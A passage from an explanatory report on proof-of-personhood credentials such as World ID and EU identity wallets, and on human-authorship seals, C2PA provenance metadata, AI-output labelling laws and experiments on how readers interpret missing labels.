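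Her phone then creates a pair of keys, as a mail server does for DKIM. She keeps the private key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. The issuer can mark her passport number as used without recording which key is hers.

To sign up to the forum, she has to show that her key is on the list. Showing the key itself would let every service she joined recognise her by it, so her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof instead. This is a cryptographic message that proves a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is roughly "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the issuer's list".

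The forum also needs to know whether she already has an account. Her phone therefore computes a code, called a nullifier, from her private key and the name of the service:

`nullifier = f(private key, service name)`

The same key and service always produce the same code, so the forum can detect if she tries to sign up again. A dating site would receive a different code, and the two sites couldn't tell that both codes were hers, even if they and the issuer compared records. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the code was calculated correctly, or she could invent a new one for every account.

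The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can open up to five accounts, and a ban on one leaves four. Adler and colleagues accept this deliberately, because they want each person to be able to get a few credentials. If there were only one issuer, anyone it refused couldn't get a credential. A banned person could keep opening new accounts if there were no limit.

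Privacy makes lost credentials harder to replace. If a thief takes her phone and the issuer has no record of which key is hers, the issuer can't tell which one to cancel. If it gives her a new key anyway, that key will produce new nullifiers, so a banned user could return to the forum by reporting a loss. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, which would soon make a stolen or sold credential useless. But unless the old nullifiers are preserved, each renewal would also let banned users return.

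### Adding other people's word

A personhood credential shows that the woman is a person but gives the forum no other reason to trust her. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, combine it with credentials that people issue to one another to record real-world relationships. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration in which two programmers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and sign credentials for each other. When Alice later asks for contributor access to a software project, she presents her personhood credential and Bob's signed confirmation that she contributes to open-source software.

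Choudhuri and colleagues formally define how a perfectly trustworthy intermediary would handle the credentials in such systems, then give protocols that achieve the same thing without one. Under their definitions, one person can't pose as many, and nobody can link a person's activity in different settings. But no protocol can make an issuer check passports carefully or stop dishonest people from vouching for each other. Requiring everyone who vouches to hold a personhood credential would at least limit how many fake people someone could invent to vouch for them.

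### How many people have one

World, originally called Worldcoin, verifies people with the Orb, a device that photographs the face and irises. Anyone who passes gets a credential called a World ID on their phone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project.

The larger counts of World's users include people who have never visited an Orb. In April 2025 the project claimed 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports that only 12.35 million holders had verified themselves. In January 2026, according to Biometric Update, nearly 40 million people used the app and over 17 million were verified. By World's count, people have used World IDs 450 million times, or about 25 times per verified person, but a later article, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to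 enterprise proof-of-humanity*, gives this figure as the number of users.

The table also draws on Fortune (2025), Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) and an undated counter on the website of Tools for Humanity. All the figures ultimately come from the company.

| Date | Verified people | Wider count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 6 million | – | Adler and colleagues |
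| January 2025 | 10 million | – | Biometric Update |
| April 2025 | 12.35 million | 26.1 million World IDs | Protos |
| June 2025 | about 13 million | – | Fortune |
| January 2026 | over 17 million | nearly 40 million app users | Biometric Update |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | – | Axios |
| Undated, probably after April 2026 | 18,038,855 | – | Tools for Humanity |

About 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), so the latest count is 0.3% of them. The online population grew by more than 240 million that year, while World verified about 7 million people.

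World's growth also seems to be slowing. It verified nearly 600,000 people a month in 2025, but at most about 350,000 a month between late January and mid-April 2026. The counter is only about 140,000 above April's figure. If the counter is up to date, enrolment has almost stopped, but the page could date from soon after April.

A service needs to know what share of its own honest users hold the credential, which could differ greatly from the world average. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 1.1 million of World's users live in North America, so an American forum that required a World ID would lose nearly all its members. The worked example of the threshold formula required 96% coverage.

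Other systems were much smaller when Adler and colleagues surveyed them. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

Credentials can spread much faster when people can create them at home. A passkey is a cryptographic key, stored on a phone or computer, that replaces a password. Shamas (2026), of the industry group behind the technology, estimates that people now use 5 billion passkeys. Apple, Google and Microsoft built them into their systems, so creating one takes seconds. Passkeys don't prove personhood, because one person can have hundreds. But their success suggests that World's main obstacle is the trip to an Orb, since the cryptography on the phone is similar enough that people would hardly notice a difference.

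### World turns to employers

World set out to reach a billion people and has verified less than 2% of that number. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that Tools for Humanity, which had about 500 staff, announced layoffs in an internal email in June 2026. Tools for Humanity also published a new strategy. According to Biometric Update, the company will charge businesses that check World IDs but keep the credential free for individuals. It will shrink its presence in most countries and concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, starting with a few cities.

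Investors are still funding World. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that the investment firm Pantera Capital led a purchase of World's cryptocurrency in July.

The main product for employers is World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. It is meant to stop criminals impersonating colleagues in video meetings. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes how it works. The system compares the face image from the Orb, a new selfie and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's picture. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but employers can extend this to 30 days. World offers to put an Orb in the employer's office so staff can enrol there.

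The early users include Bain Capital and Pantera. Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have bought World's token, so they profit if the project succeeds. Torpey adds that World had named no bank as a customer, although it launched the product as part of a set of tools for banks.

A company can decide which calls require the badge, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). This gets around the coverage problem, because a firm with 300 employees can tell all of them to enrol and then refuse anyone without a badge at internal meetings, excluding almost no employees. Ozment and Schechter described the same method in companies that bought fax machines to connect their own offices. World's plan to concentrate on a few cities follows similar reasoning, since a credential is more useful when the people someone deals with also have it.

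But success in offices may not carry over to the open internet. An employer wants to know that the person on screen is its own finance director, and Nusca reports that the badge shows people are who they claim to be. An anonymous forum needs to confirm that a user is a person without learning which one. A company could reasonably pay to verify identities even if no forum ever asked for anonymous proof of personhood.

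### Government wallets and age checks

Governments have an advantage over World because they have already checked most of their citizens' identities. India has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people in Aadhaar, a national identity system that uses fingerprints and iris scans to stop people from registering twice. Aadhaar shows that a country can give nearly every resident a single ID number. But its purpose is to identify the holder, so it isn't a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define the term. British Columbia's Person Credential is closer to their definition, and they call it particularly relevant.

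The European Union's 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer a digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can prove a single fact from them, such as the holder's age. Using it is voluntary, but very large online platforms must accept it from users who choose to log in with it, and many banks and other regulated businesses will have to accept it from late 2027. Gmail's rule requires senders to provide proof, but these rules only require services to accept it, so a platform can comply and still admit people who have no wallet.

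If all 450 million people in the EU used a wallet, they would make up about 7.5% of the world's internet users, but coverage could be close to complete for a Danish newspaper's comment section. The wallet would still need something like a nullifier to limit each person to one account. The regulation gives people a right to use pseudonyms but doesn't require wallets to limit each person to one per service. Adler and colleagues also warn that details such as an identity document's validity period could help someone link its holder's activity.

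A wallet can be available without many people using it. The UK's digital card for military veterans reached 23,000 downloads in its first year, which Biometric Update calls a "rare, modest" success. The country has about two million veterans, so around 1% of them downloaded it.

Age-verification laws could give many more people a reason to install a wallet. Since July 2025 the UK has required "highly effective" age checks for online pornography, and about half of US states have similar laws. Since December 2025 Australia has required major social platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. But these laws don't require a reusable credential. A site can often estimate someone's age from a selfie, which leaves nothing on the phone for the next site to check. Australian platforms also can't make government identification the only option.

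Still, people may get tired of repeatedly proving their age, and a reusable proof would save them the trouble. Phone makers may supply part of the system. A California law passed in 2025 will require operating systems, from January 2027, to ask for the user's age during setup and pass an age range to apps. The law doesn't require anyone to check the age entered, so this proves very little. But it would create a standard channel from the phone to its apps, which could later carry a stronger credential.

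Even reliable proof of age doesn't limit how many accounts someone opens. A person with a credential showing they are over 18 could use it to open a hundred accounts on the same site, unless the site could tell that it had been used before. Age checks could lead people to install wallets on their phones, but a service would still have to ask for proof of uniqueness to limit each person's accounts.

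### Who could play Gmail's part?

Gmail could impose its rules because senders needed to reach its users and most legitimate mail already complied. No organisation is in that position with personhood credentials, though several kinds have some of Gmail's power.

| Possible enforcer | Source of its power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | People want to reach friends and audiences there | Refused users can go to a rival |
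| Phone makers and app stores | Apple and Google control the software on nearly all smartphones | A phone can't tell whether its owner has another phone or account |
| Ticket sellers | Fans often can't buy elsewhere | Most people buy tickets only occasionally |
| Employers | They can make enrolment a condition of work | The requirement covers only their own staff and meetings |
| Governments | They can pass laws and already issue identity documents | Courts may object, and services operate across borders |

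Social platforms have the most to gain from removing fake accounts, but they lose advertising income with each honest user they refuse. Adler and colleagues mention speculation that some platforms tolerate AI-run accounts because those accounts make the audience look larger. Platforms are therefore more likely to start by rewarding verification than by requiring it. Tinder, for example, is expanding a verification trial from Japan to the United States, according to Axios. Users can verify that a real person is behind their profile, but people who don't can still use the app.

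A ticket seller is in a much better position to require credentials. If 100,000 people want 10,000 seats and at least 10,000 of them hold a credential, the seller can refuse everyone else and still sell out. The fans it turns away bear the harm. In the threshold formula, refusing an honest customer loses the seller almost no revenue, so it can require credentials while coverage is still low. In April 2026 World announced a product that lets artists reserve tickets for verified people. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to use it for some of the tickets on its 2027 tour.

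India's railways have already gone further, and since July 2025 have required customers to verify themselves with Aadhaar before booking last-minute tickets online. Touts had been using automated software to buy up these tickets. The railways didn't have to persuade people to get a new credential, because most Indian adults already had an Aadhaar number.

The following rules show how varied the existing requirements are:

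| Requirement | In force since | Who must comply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's Community Notes | 2024 or earlier | Contributors to its fact-checking feature | A phone number that no other contributor uses |
| Indian Railways | July 2025 | People booking last-minute tickets online | A verified Aadhaar identity |
| UK age checks | July 2025 | People viewing online pornography | That they are adults |
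| Australian age limit | December 2025 | Holders of accounts on major social platforms | That they are 16 or over, if the platform's checks leave doubt |
| World ID for Zoom | October 2026 | Participants in meetings for which an employer requires it | A match with an Orb-verified person |

Only World ID for Zoom relies on a personhood credential, and each employer decides whether to require it.

In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Nick Pickles, who works for Tools for Humanity, argues that automated accounts could break ordinary online services, including ticket sales and appointment booking. If he is right, the first strict requirements are likely to cover scarce things such as concert seats and appointments, where limiting each person to one is useful even if an AI system does the booking.

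### Exclusion and consent

Any requirement would shut out people who can't get the credential. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. An iris scan could help people without identity documents, but they would have to travel to an Orb, and World plans to cut back its operations in most countries.

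Adler and colleagues recommend using credentials to unlock extra features while keeping the basic service open to everyone. They admit that this may not protect people who choose not to get a credential, since readers might discount what those people write. But they argue that services will become more suspicious of all strangers as AI-run accounts become more convincing, which could hurt the same groups. The argument is fair, but it supports offering a credential more than requiring one.

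Torpey lists several orders against World over how it collects biometric data. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning people's faces and irises, calling the collection of these images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court told World to delete the data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them its token. The Philippine privacy commission stopped the project that October for a similar reason. German regulators found that the project broke European data protection law, according to Biometric Update. Adler and colleagues note that some early restrictions elsewhere were later lifted.

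World replies that it keeps no central database of people and that the Orb's signed image stays on the user's phone. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, points out that the software is open for inspection. These measures may reduce the danger of a leak, but they don't address courts' and regulators' objections to the payment. The token gave people a reason to enrol before the credential was useful, much as Bitcoin's extra rewards did in Thaler's example. Without it, World needs another incentive, which an employer can supply by installing an Orb in the office. But staff may find it hard to refuse, so their consent could be open to the same objection.

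### Issuer power and lost anonymity

An issuer could abuse its position by creating false credentials for its own use or refusing people it dislikes. Adler and colleagues worry that a hostile government could silence dissidents by keeping credentials from them. An issuer might also control which services can check its credentials. In India, for example, private companies have to apply for permission to verify people through Aadhaar.

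To address this, the paper recommends having several issuers and independent audits. More issuers would give people more choice but, as with caller ID authentication, one careless issuer could undermine the rest. Adler and Hitzig, two of the paper's lead authors, had ties to OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World's parent company. The paper discloses this and says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

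People who fear losing anonymity can point to South Korea, which from 2007 required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of a Korean web portal and its social network. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

The strongest argument for Adler's design over ordinary identity checks is that a forum using personhood credentials wouldn't need to store identity numbers, so hackers would have much less to steal. But the design hides only the credential, so a website can still recognise someone by her browser settings, and a dishonest one could tell her to upload her passport to "renew" her credential. If services find the private method harder to set up, they may choose ordinary identity checks. People who fear exposure may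 stay silent even when the cryptography works, because they have no practical way to check it.

### Sold and borrowed credentials

A criminal who can't enrol a thousand times could pay a thousand people to lend him their credentials. Similar markets already exist. Workers solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in new accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022.

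Limits on each credential make this trade harder. One worker can solve thousands of CAPTCHAs for the same website, but if the site allows only one account per credential, he can sell access to it only once, and the criminal has to find a new person for each account. If each person charged $20, a thousand accounts would cost $20,000. That would ruin most spammers, but it might not deter someone running a profitable investment fraud, and a government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford it.

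World's selfie check makes lending a credential even harder, because the person who enrolled has to appear in front of the phone. But the check works only at the moment it is done, so if a forum requires a selfie only at sign-up, the holder can take it and then hand over the account.

### When an agent acts for a verified person

A personhood credential records a check that the issuer made at enrolment. A proof later sent to a forum shows that it came from a person or program with access to a valid key. It doesn't show whether the credential holder wrote the accompanying message herself or her AI agent did.

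This gap mattered less when few people had agents. But in October 2026, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent in about six weeks. That is roughly nine times the number of North American users that Axios reported for World nearly three years after its launch. OpenAI's own agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through their owner's accounts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

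Adler and colleagues recognised that a service would struggle to detect an agent taking over after a person signs up. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but an agent can easily keep to a human schedule. A video call is easier to check because Zoom can compare the live picture with the enrolled face, but a forum can't make a similar comparison for a written comment.

Some companies instead let people delegate to agents openly. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets a verified person pass their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that it acts for a unique person. If someone sends 50 agents to a ticket site that allows two tickets per person, the site can recognise that all 50 belong to the same customer and sell that customer only two tickets.

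The proof doesn't show that the customer approved a particular purchase. The technology companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to check that a person has approved some kinds of action, according to Axios. The proof also doesn't show whom to sue if an agent causes harm. Adler and colleagues note that the site can suspend the credential, but the victim can't use it to identify the holder.

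A personhood credential is therefore better at limiting the number of accounts than at keeping machines out. Someone who wants to fake a hundred supporters on a forum needs a hundred credentials, whether he writes the posts himself or has an agent do it. But a forum can't guarantee conversation between humans by checking credentials, because any member may be letting an agent write.

Adler and colleagues also suggest that agents without a credential could come to look suspicious, just as sellers who withhold information do in Grossman and Milgrom's unraveling argument. That can't work yet because most honest owners of agents have no personhood credential to lend them.

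Yet Amazon blocked the agent Muse shortly after its launch, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). World cites the block as a reason for agents to carry proof of a person behind them. Amazon may have had commercial motives unrelated to abuse. A shop also loses less by blocking an agent than by blocking a person, since the customer can still visit the site and buy the item herself. Websites may therefore start refusing agents without credentials long before they refuse people without them.

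## How far have human-authorship attestations spread, and what can they prove?

Authors have registered about 7,000 books as human-written in the United States and Britain, a tiny fraction of the books on sale. Several camera makers sign photographs, but no one has published a figure for the share of online images that carry a valid signature. An attestation can show who vouched for a work, but it is much harder to show that a person made it, especially if it is text.

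### Declarations by authors

The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, runs the best-known scheme. Its "Human Authored" seal is a certification mark, a trademark that others may use only if they meet the owner's standard. To use the seal, an author must register each book and attest, by agreeing to licence terms, that it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. The author then receives a registration number. The Guild uses Veriff, an identity-checking company, to confirm authors' identities. Readers can search the Guild's database by title, author or registration number.

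The author signs a promise. A reader who looks up the number learns that someone with a verified identity made that promise about that book.

Authors also promise less than the seal suggests. The Authors Guild allows them to use AI for research, brainstorming, outlining, tables of contents and indexes, so a novelist could take her whole plot from a chatbot and still qualify if she wrote the sentences herself.

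A dishonest author can sign a false attestation. Registration is free for Guild members and $10 a title for other US authors. The identity check makes a lie traceable and the licence gives the Guild a contract to enforce, but the Guild would first have to show that a machine wrote the text. In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026), an organiser of a similar Canadian scheme recalls that one of the first questions he received was how he would verify honest use. He thinks critics focus too much on absolute proof, and he dislikes people secretly running others' books through AI detectors.

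Other schemes rely on even less. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes one that charged $50 a year for a seal and asked authors to pledge not to use AI-generated content. It also mentions a cover artist who swore that a picture was made without AI and turned out to be lying.

The Guild's identity check is more useful against impersonation. In its annual report, the Authors Guild (2026) describes AI-generated books that used real authors' names and biographies to steal sales. An impostor would have trouble registering such a book under the real author's name. DMARC has a similar strength and weakness. It stops a fraudster from forging example.com but lets him authenticate scams from a domain he owns.

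Literary Hub reported the Guild's totals in March 2026, when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members and publishers. The Society of Authors launched a British version that month, and *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) gives figures for it. *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (Entangled Text, 2026) covers the newest scheme.

| Scheme | Date of count | Authors | Titles | Source |
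|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since January 2025 | March 2026 | over 3,000 | 5,000 | Literary Hub |
| United Kingdom, since March 2026 | September 2026 | over 1,400 | over 2,000 | Dillon |
| Canada, since November 2026 | – | open to almost 3,000 members | no count yet | Entangled Text |

The American and British schemes each registered about 350 titles a month. US authors and publishers release more than a million new titles a year, counting self-published books, so coverage is well below 1%. A bookshop that refused uncertified books today would have almost nothing to sell. Coverage is low partly because the American scheme was open only to Guild members for its first year and the British one still excludes non-members.

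Publishers also disagree about whether a seal is the right approach. According to Entangled Text, Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. The requirement could help a publisher hold an author to account, but it doesn't give readers a label on the cover.

### Provenance metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Users see it as "Content Credentials". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI.

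Suppose a reporter photographs a flood. Her camera computes a hash of the picture, adds statements such as the camera model and the time, and signs them with a private key. A certificate links that key to the camera maker, much as an HTTPS certificate links a key to a website. If she crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software can add its own signed record of the edit. A reader's browser or a verification website checks the signatures and shows the photo's recorded history.

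The signer is usually a device or a software company. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that trust in a record depends on trust in its signer, and that even a valid record doesn't prove the content true. A genuine photograph of a flood can carry a false caption, or be presented as recent when it is ten years old.

Even the technical guarantee is limited. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the C2PA specifications. The first is that a checker can detect tampering with the credentials. The second is that it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions that the signature doesn't protect. The paper argues that a sound system should detect a change anywhere in the file, including its other metadata. It also criticises C2PA's supporters for sometimes overstating what the technology can do.

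A dishonest user can strip out a manifest and attach a new one with different statements. The new signature will be valid, so the reader has to notice that the signer has changed. A subtler attack exploits "soft bindings", which are fingerprints computed from the content so that a service can match a copy to its lost credentials. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can craft a picture whose fingerprint matches that of someone else's picture, so that the service gives it the other picture's legitimate history.

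The easiest option for a dishonest person is to remove the credentials. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads do this, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Honest people lose their credentials in the same ways, just as phone calls lose their signatures on older networks. Missing credentials are therefore very weak evidence of anything.

### A signed photograph and a signed essay

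Suppose a student has to write an essay about the flood. He asks a chatbot for one, reads it on his phone and types it word for word into a text editor on his laptop. The editor signs the finished file with a statement that he typed it there that afternoon. The signature is as valid as the one on the reporter's photograph, and the statement is true, but the editor would have signed the same statement if he had written the essay himself.

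A camera that signs photos can observe more of how the work is made than a text editor that signs writing. The camera receives light from the scene and signs the result, so to get a signature on an AI-generated image of a flood, someone has to photograph it on a screen or in print, tamper with the camera, or steal its key. The text editor receives only keystrokes, so it can't observe where the words came from.

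An invented example shows how much a signature should change a reader's judgement. Of 10,000 flood pictures, half are real and half are AI-generated. Cameras have signed 5% of the real ones (250 pictures), and forgers have obtained camera signatures for 0.1% of the fakes (5 pictures) by photographing them on screens. A signed picture is then 98% likely to be real. Of 10,000 essays, half are copied from a chatbot, and 5% of each half carry a text editor's signature. That makes 250 signed essays of each kind, so a signed essay is still 50% likely to be a copy.

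The chatbot's maker may have a better chance of catching the student than the editor's maker does. Some AI companies now add a statistical watermark to text, a pattern in the choice of words that a detector can recognise. *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026) reports that the French AI company Mistral has begun doing this. Retyping the essay removes any signed metadata but preserves the words, so a watermark in them could survive. The student could weaken the watermark by rephrasing the text, or avoid it by using a model that doesn't add one.

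### Records of the writing process

A third kind of attestation records how someone made the work. A text editor might log each keystroke, deletion and paste, and when it happened. Grammarly, a writing-software company, sells such a tool, which separates typed text from pasted text. The software company vouches for the log, and a teacher or publisher sees a summary or a replay of the document being written. An illustrator could offer a recording of her screen.

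A record of the student's keystrokes provides more evidence than a signature on the finished essay. Someone copying from a phone tends to type steadily from start to finish, while someone composing an essay usually pauses, deletes sentences and moves paragraphs. But a student who is copying can pause and make false starts on purpose, and a program can generate keystrokes that look like a person's.

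Without such a program, retyping a 1,000-word essay at 40 words a minute takes 25 minutes, and an 80,000-word novel takes about 33 hours. That much typing might deter someone who wants to publish a hundred AI-written novels, but not a student with one essay to hand in.

Process records can also count against honest writers. A person who types up a handwritten draft produces a log much like the copier's, and someone who dictates may produce almost no keystrokes. Others may not want a teacher or publisher to see every abandoned sentence. If creators fill in the record themselves, some will make mistakes, as some did in the study of social media feeds.

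There appears to be no published count of essays, books or articles that carry a process record, so we can't estimate coverage even roughly.

### How much media carries credentials, and who sees them?

Leica released the first consumer camera with built-in C2PA signing in October 2023. *Dream machine* (2026) lists support in Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon cameras, mostly in professional lines, and in editing programs such as Photoshop. Google's Pixel 10 phones, on sale since 2025, sign photos from their built-in camera app by default. There seem to be no totals for how many devices with this feature are in use or how many owners have turned it on.

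The share of online images with intact credentials is also unknown. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites the nearest figure, from a 2018 study in which only 3% of images on the internet had copyright metadata. Most of that metadata was probably unsigned text, which cameras and agencies had been adding for years, so signed credentials could well be rarer.

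There is better data on whether platforms label AI-generated images and videos. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 items to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for its October 2025 audit. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own AI tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

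Some of these failures began before the upload. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. But Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site. If Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's tools each supplied a third of the items, a platform that recognised everything except Meta's would score 67%. Meta's omission could therefore account for most of the shortfall at LinkedIn and Pinterest.

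Platforms may also read the credentials without showing them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that some platforms use the data only internally. In 2025, journalists uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed its origin, in an easily missed place. Most of the others removed or ignored the credentials.

All three tests used AI-generated files and counted visible labels, so they don't measure how often a camera's signature survives an upload, which is what the reporter needs to know.

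Industry membership hasn't been a reliable sign of adoption. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), but Meta was already on the committee when it failed both audits. Total counts are hard to interpret too. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, but we can't calculate what share that is without knowing how many AI-generated items TikTok carries.

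### Laws that label machine output

New laws are pushing AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

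The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* explains that people and organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an unlabelled news article may be entirely machine-written even if the newspaper follows the law.

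The Commission's code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. Williams reports that Mistral turned marking on by default in its Vibe app, but developers who use its models through its programming interface have to turn it on themselves.

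California passed an AI transparency law in 2024 and amended it in 2025 and again on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the latest version, which requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as is technically feasible, and to offer a free tool for checking it. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The September amendment removed both an exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users and the duty to offer users a visible label. The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't affect the student's essay.

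The 2025 amendment added duties for platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature and, for cameras, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed.

| Date | Law | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU, Article 50 | AI providers and some users of AI | Mark AI output; disclose deepfakes and some text |
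| 2 August 2026 | California | Large AI providers | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio |
| 30 September 2026 | California | AI providers of any size | Meet the revised disclosure rules |
| 2 December 2026 | EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems on the market before August | Mark AI output |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data and show it to users |
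| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and other capture devices | Include provenance data by default |

Most of these duties concern machine output. If AI companies have to mark their output, people may assume that unmarked work is human, which is safe only when nearly all AI output carries a mark. A human-authorship seal supports the opposite default. When authors have to attest to their own work, people may assume that unattested work comes from a machine, which is safe only when nearly all human work carries an attestation.

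Marks on AI output are easier to mandate than marks on human work because a few companies produce much of the AI output, just as a few senders account for much of the world's email. Regulators can contact those companies, but not everyone who takes photographs or writes essays. However, someone who wants to deceive can easily evade the requirement by choosing a tool that adds no mark, or by downloading a model and turning the marking off.

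The audits show that a missing label is so far only weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose half of the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels 14% of those, as Instagram did in March 2026. An unlabelled picture then has a 46% chance of being AI-generated. If the platform labels 67% of them, as LinkedIn did, the chance is 25%. The chance would be higher for deceptive pictures, because their makers have a reason to avoid labels.

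Readers can't easily check for themselves either. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

California's plan goes further than the EU's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) summarises it as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying both labels prominently. The 2028 camera rule comes closest to attesting human work. If it takes effect as planned, it could considerably increase the share of photographs covered as people replace their phones, but it will not affect text.

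The September amendment's author, quoted in the same analysis, warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. Experiments suggest the danger is real.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named the problem in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They showed people true and false news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. In their first experiment, with 5,271 participants, the warnings made people slightly less likely to believe the headlines that carried them but more likely to believe the false headlines without a warning.

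In a second experiment, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, that fell to 16% for the labelled ones but rose to 36% for the unlabelled ones. At these rates, warnings reduce overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than 30% of them, because they prevent 14 shares per 100 labelled headlines but add 6 per 100 unlabelled ones.

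Readers seem to make this inference even when they know how the labels work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists when the labelling policy is explained to participants.

An AI label on a picture doesn't mean the accompanying claim is false, since an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that an earlier experiment used only misleading AI-generated images, so it couldn't measure how labels affect people's responses to human-made ones. Its own survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU included both AI-generated and human-made images. According to *Unspectacular Feed*'s summary, labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, but they also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made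 images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI-generated ones. People were treating a label about how the picture was made as evidence of whether the claim was true.

The effects of labels on other outcomes vary. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Each participant saw one message, so the experiment can't show how people would treat unlabelled messages in a feed that also has labelled ones.

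*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which should represent the public better than the volunteer panels used in most of this research. Participants who saw an article with an AI label judged it less accurate than those who saw it without one, but the label's wider effects were limited.

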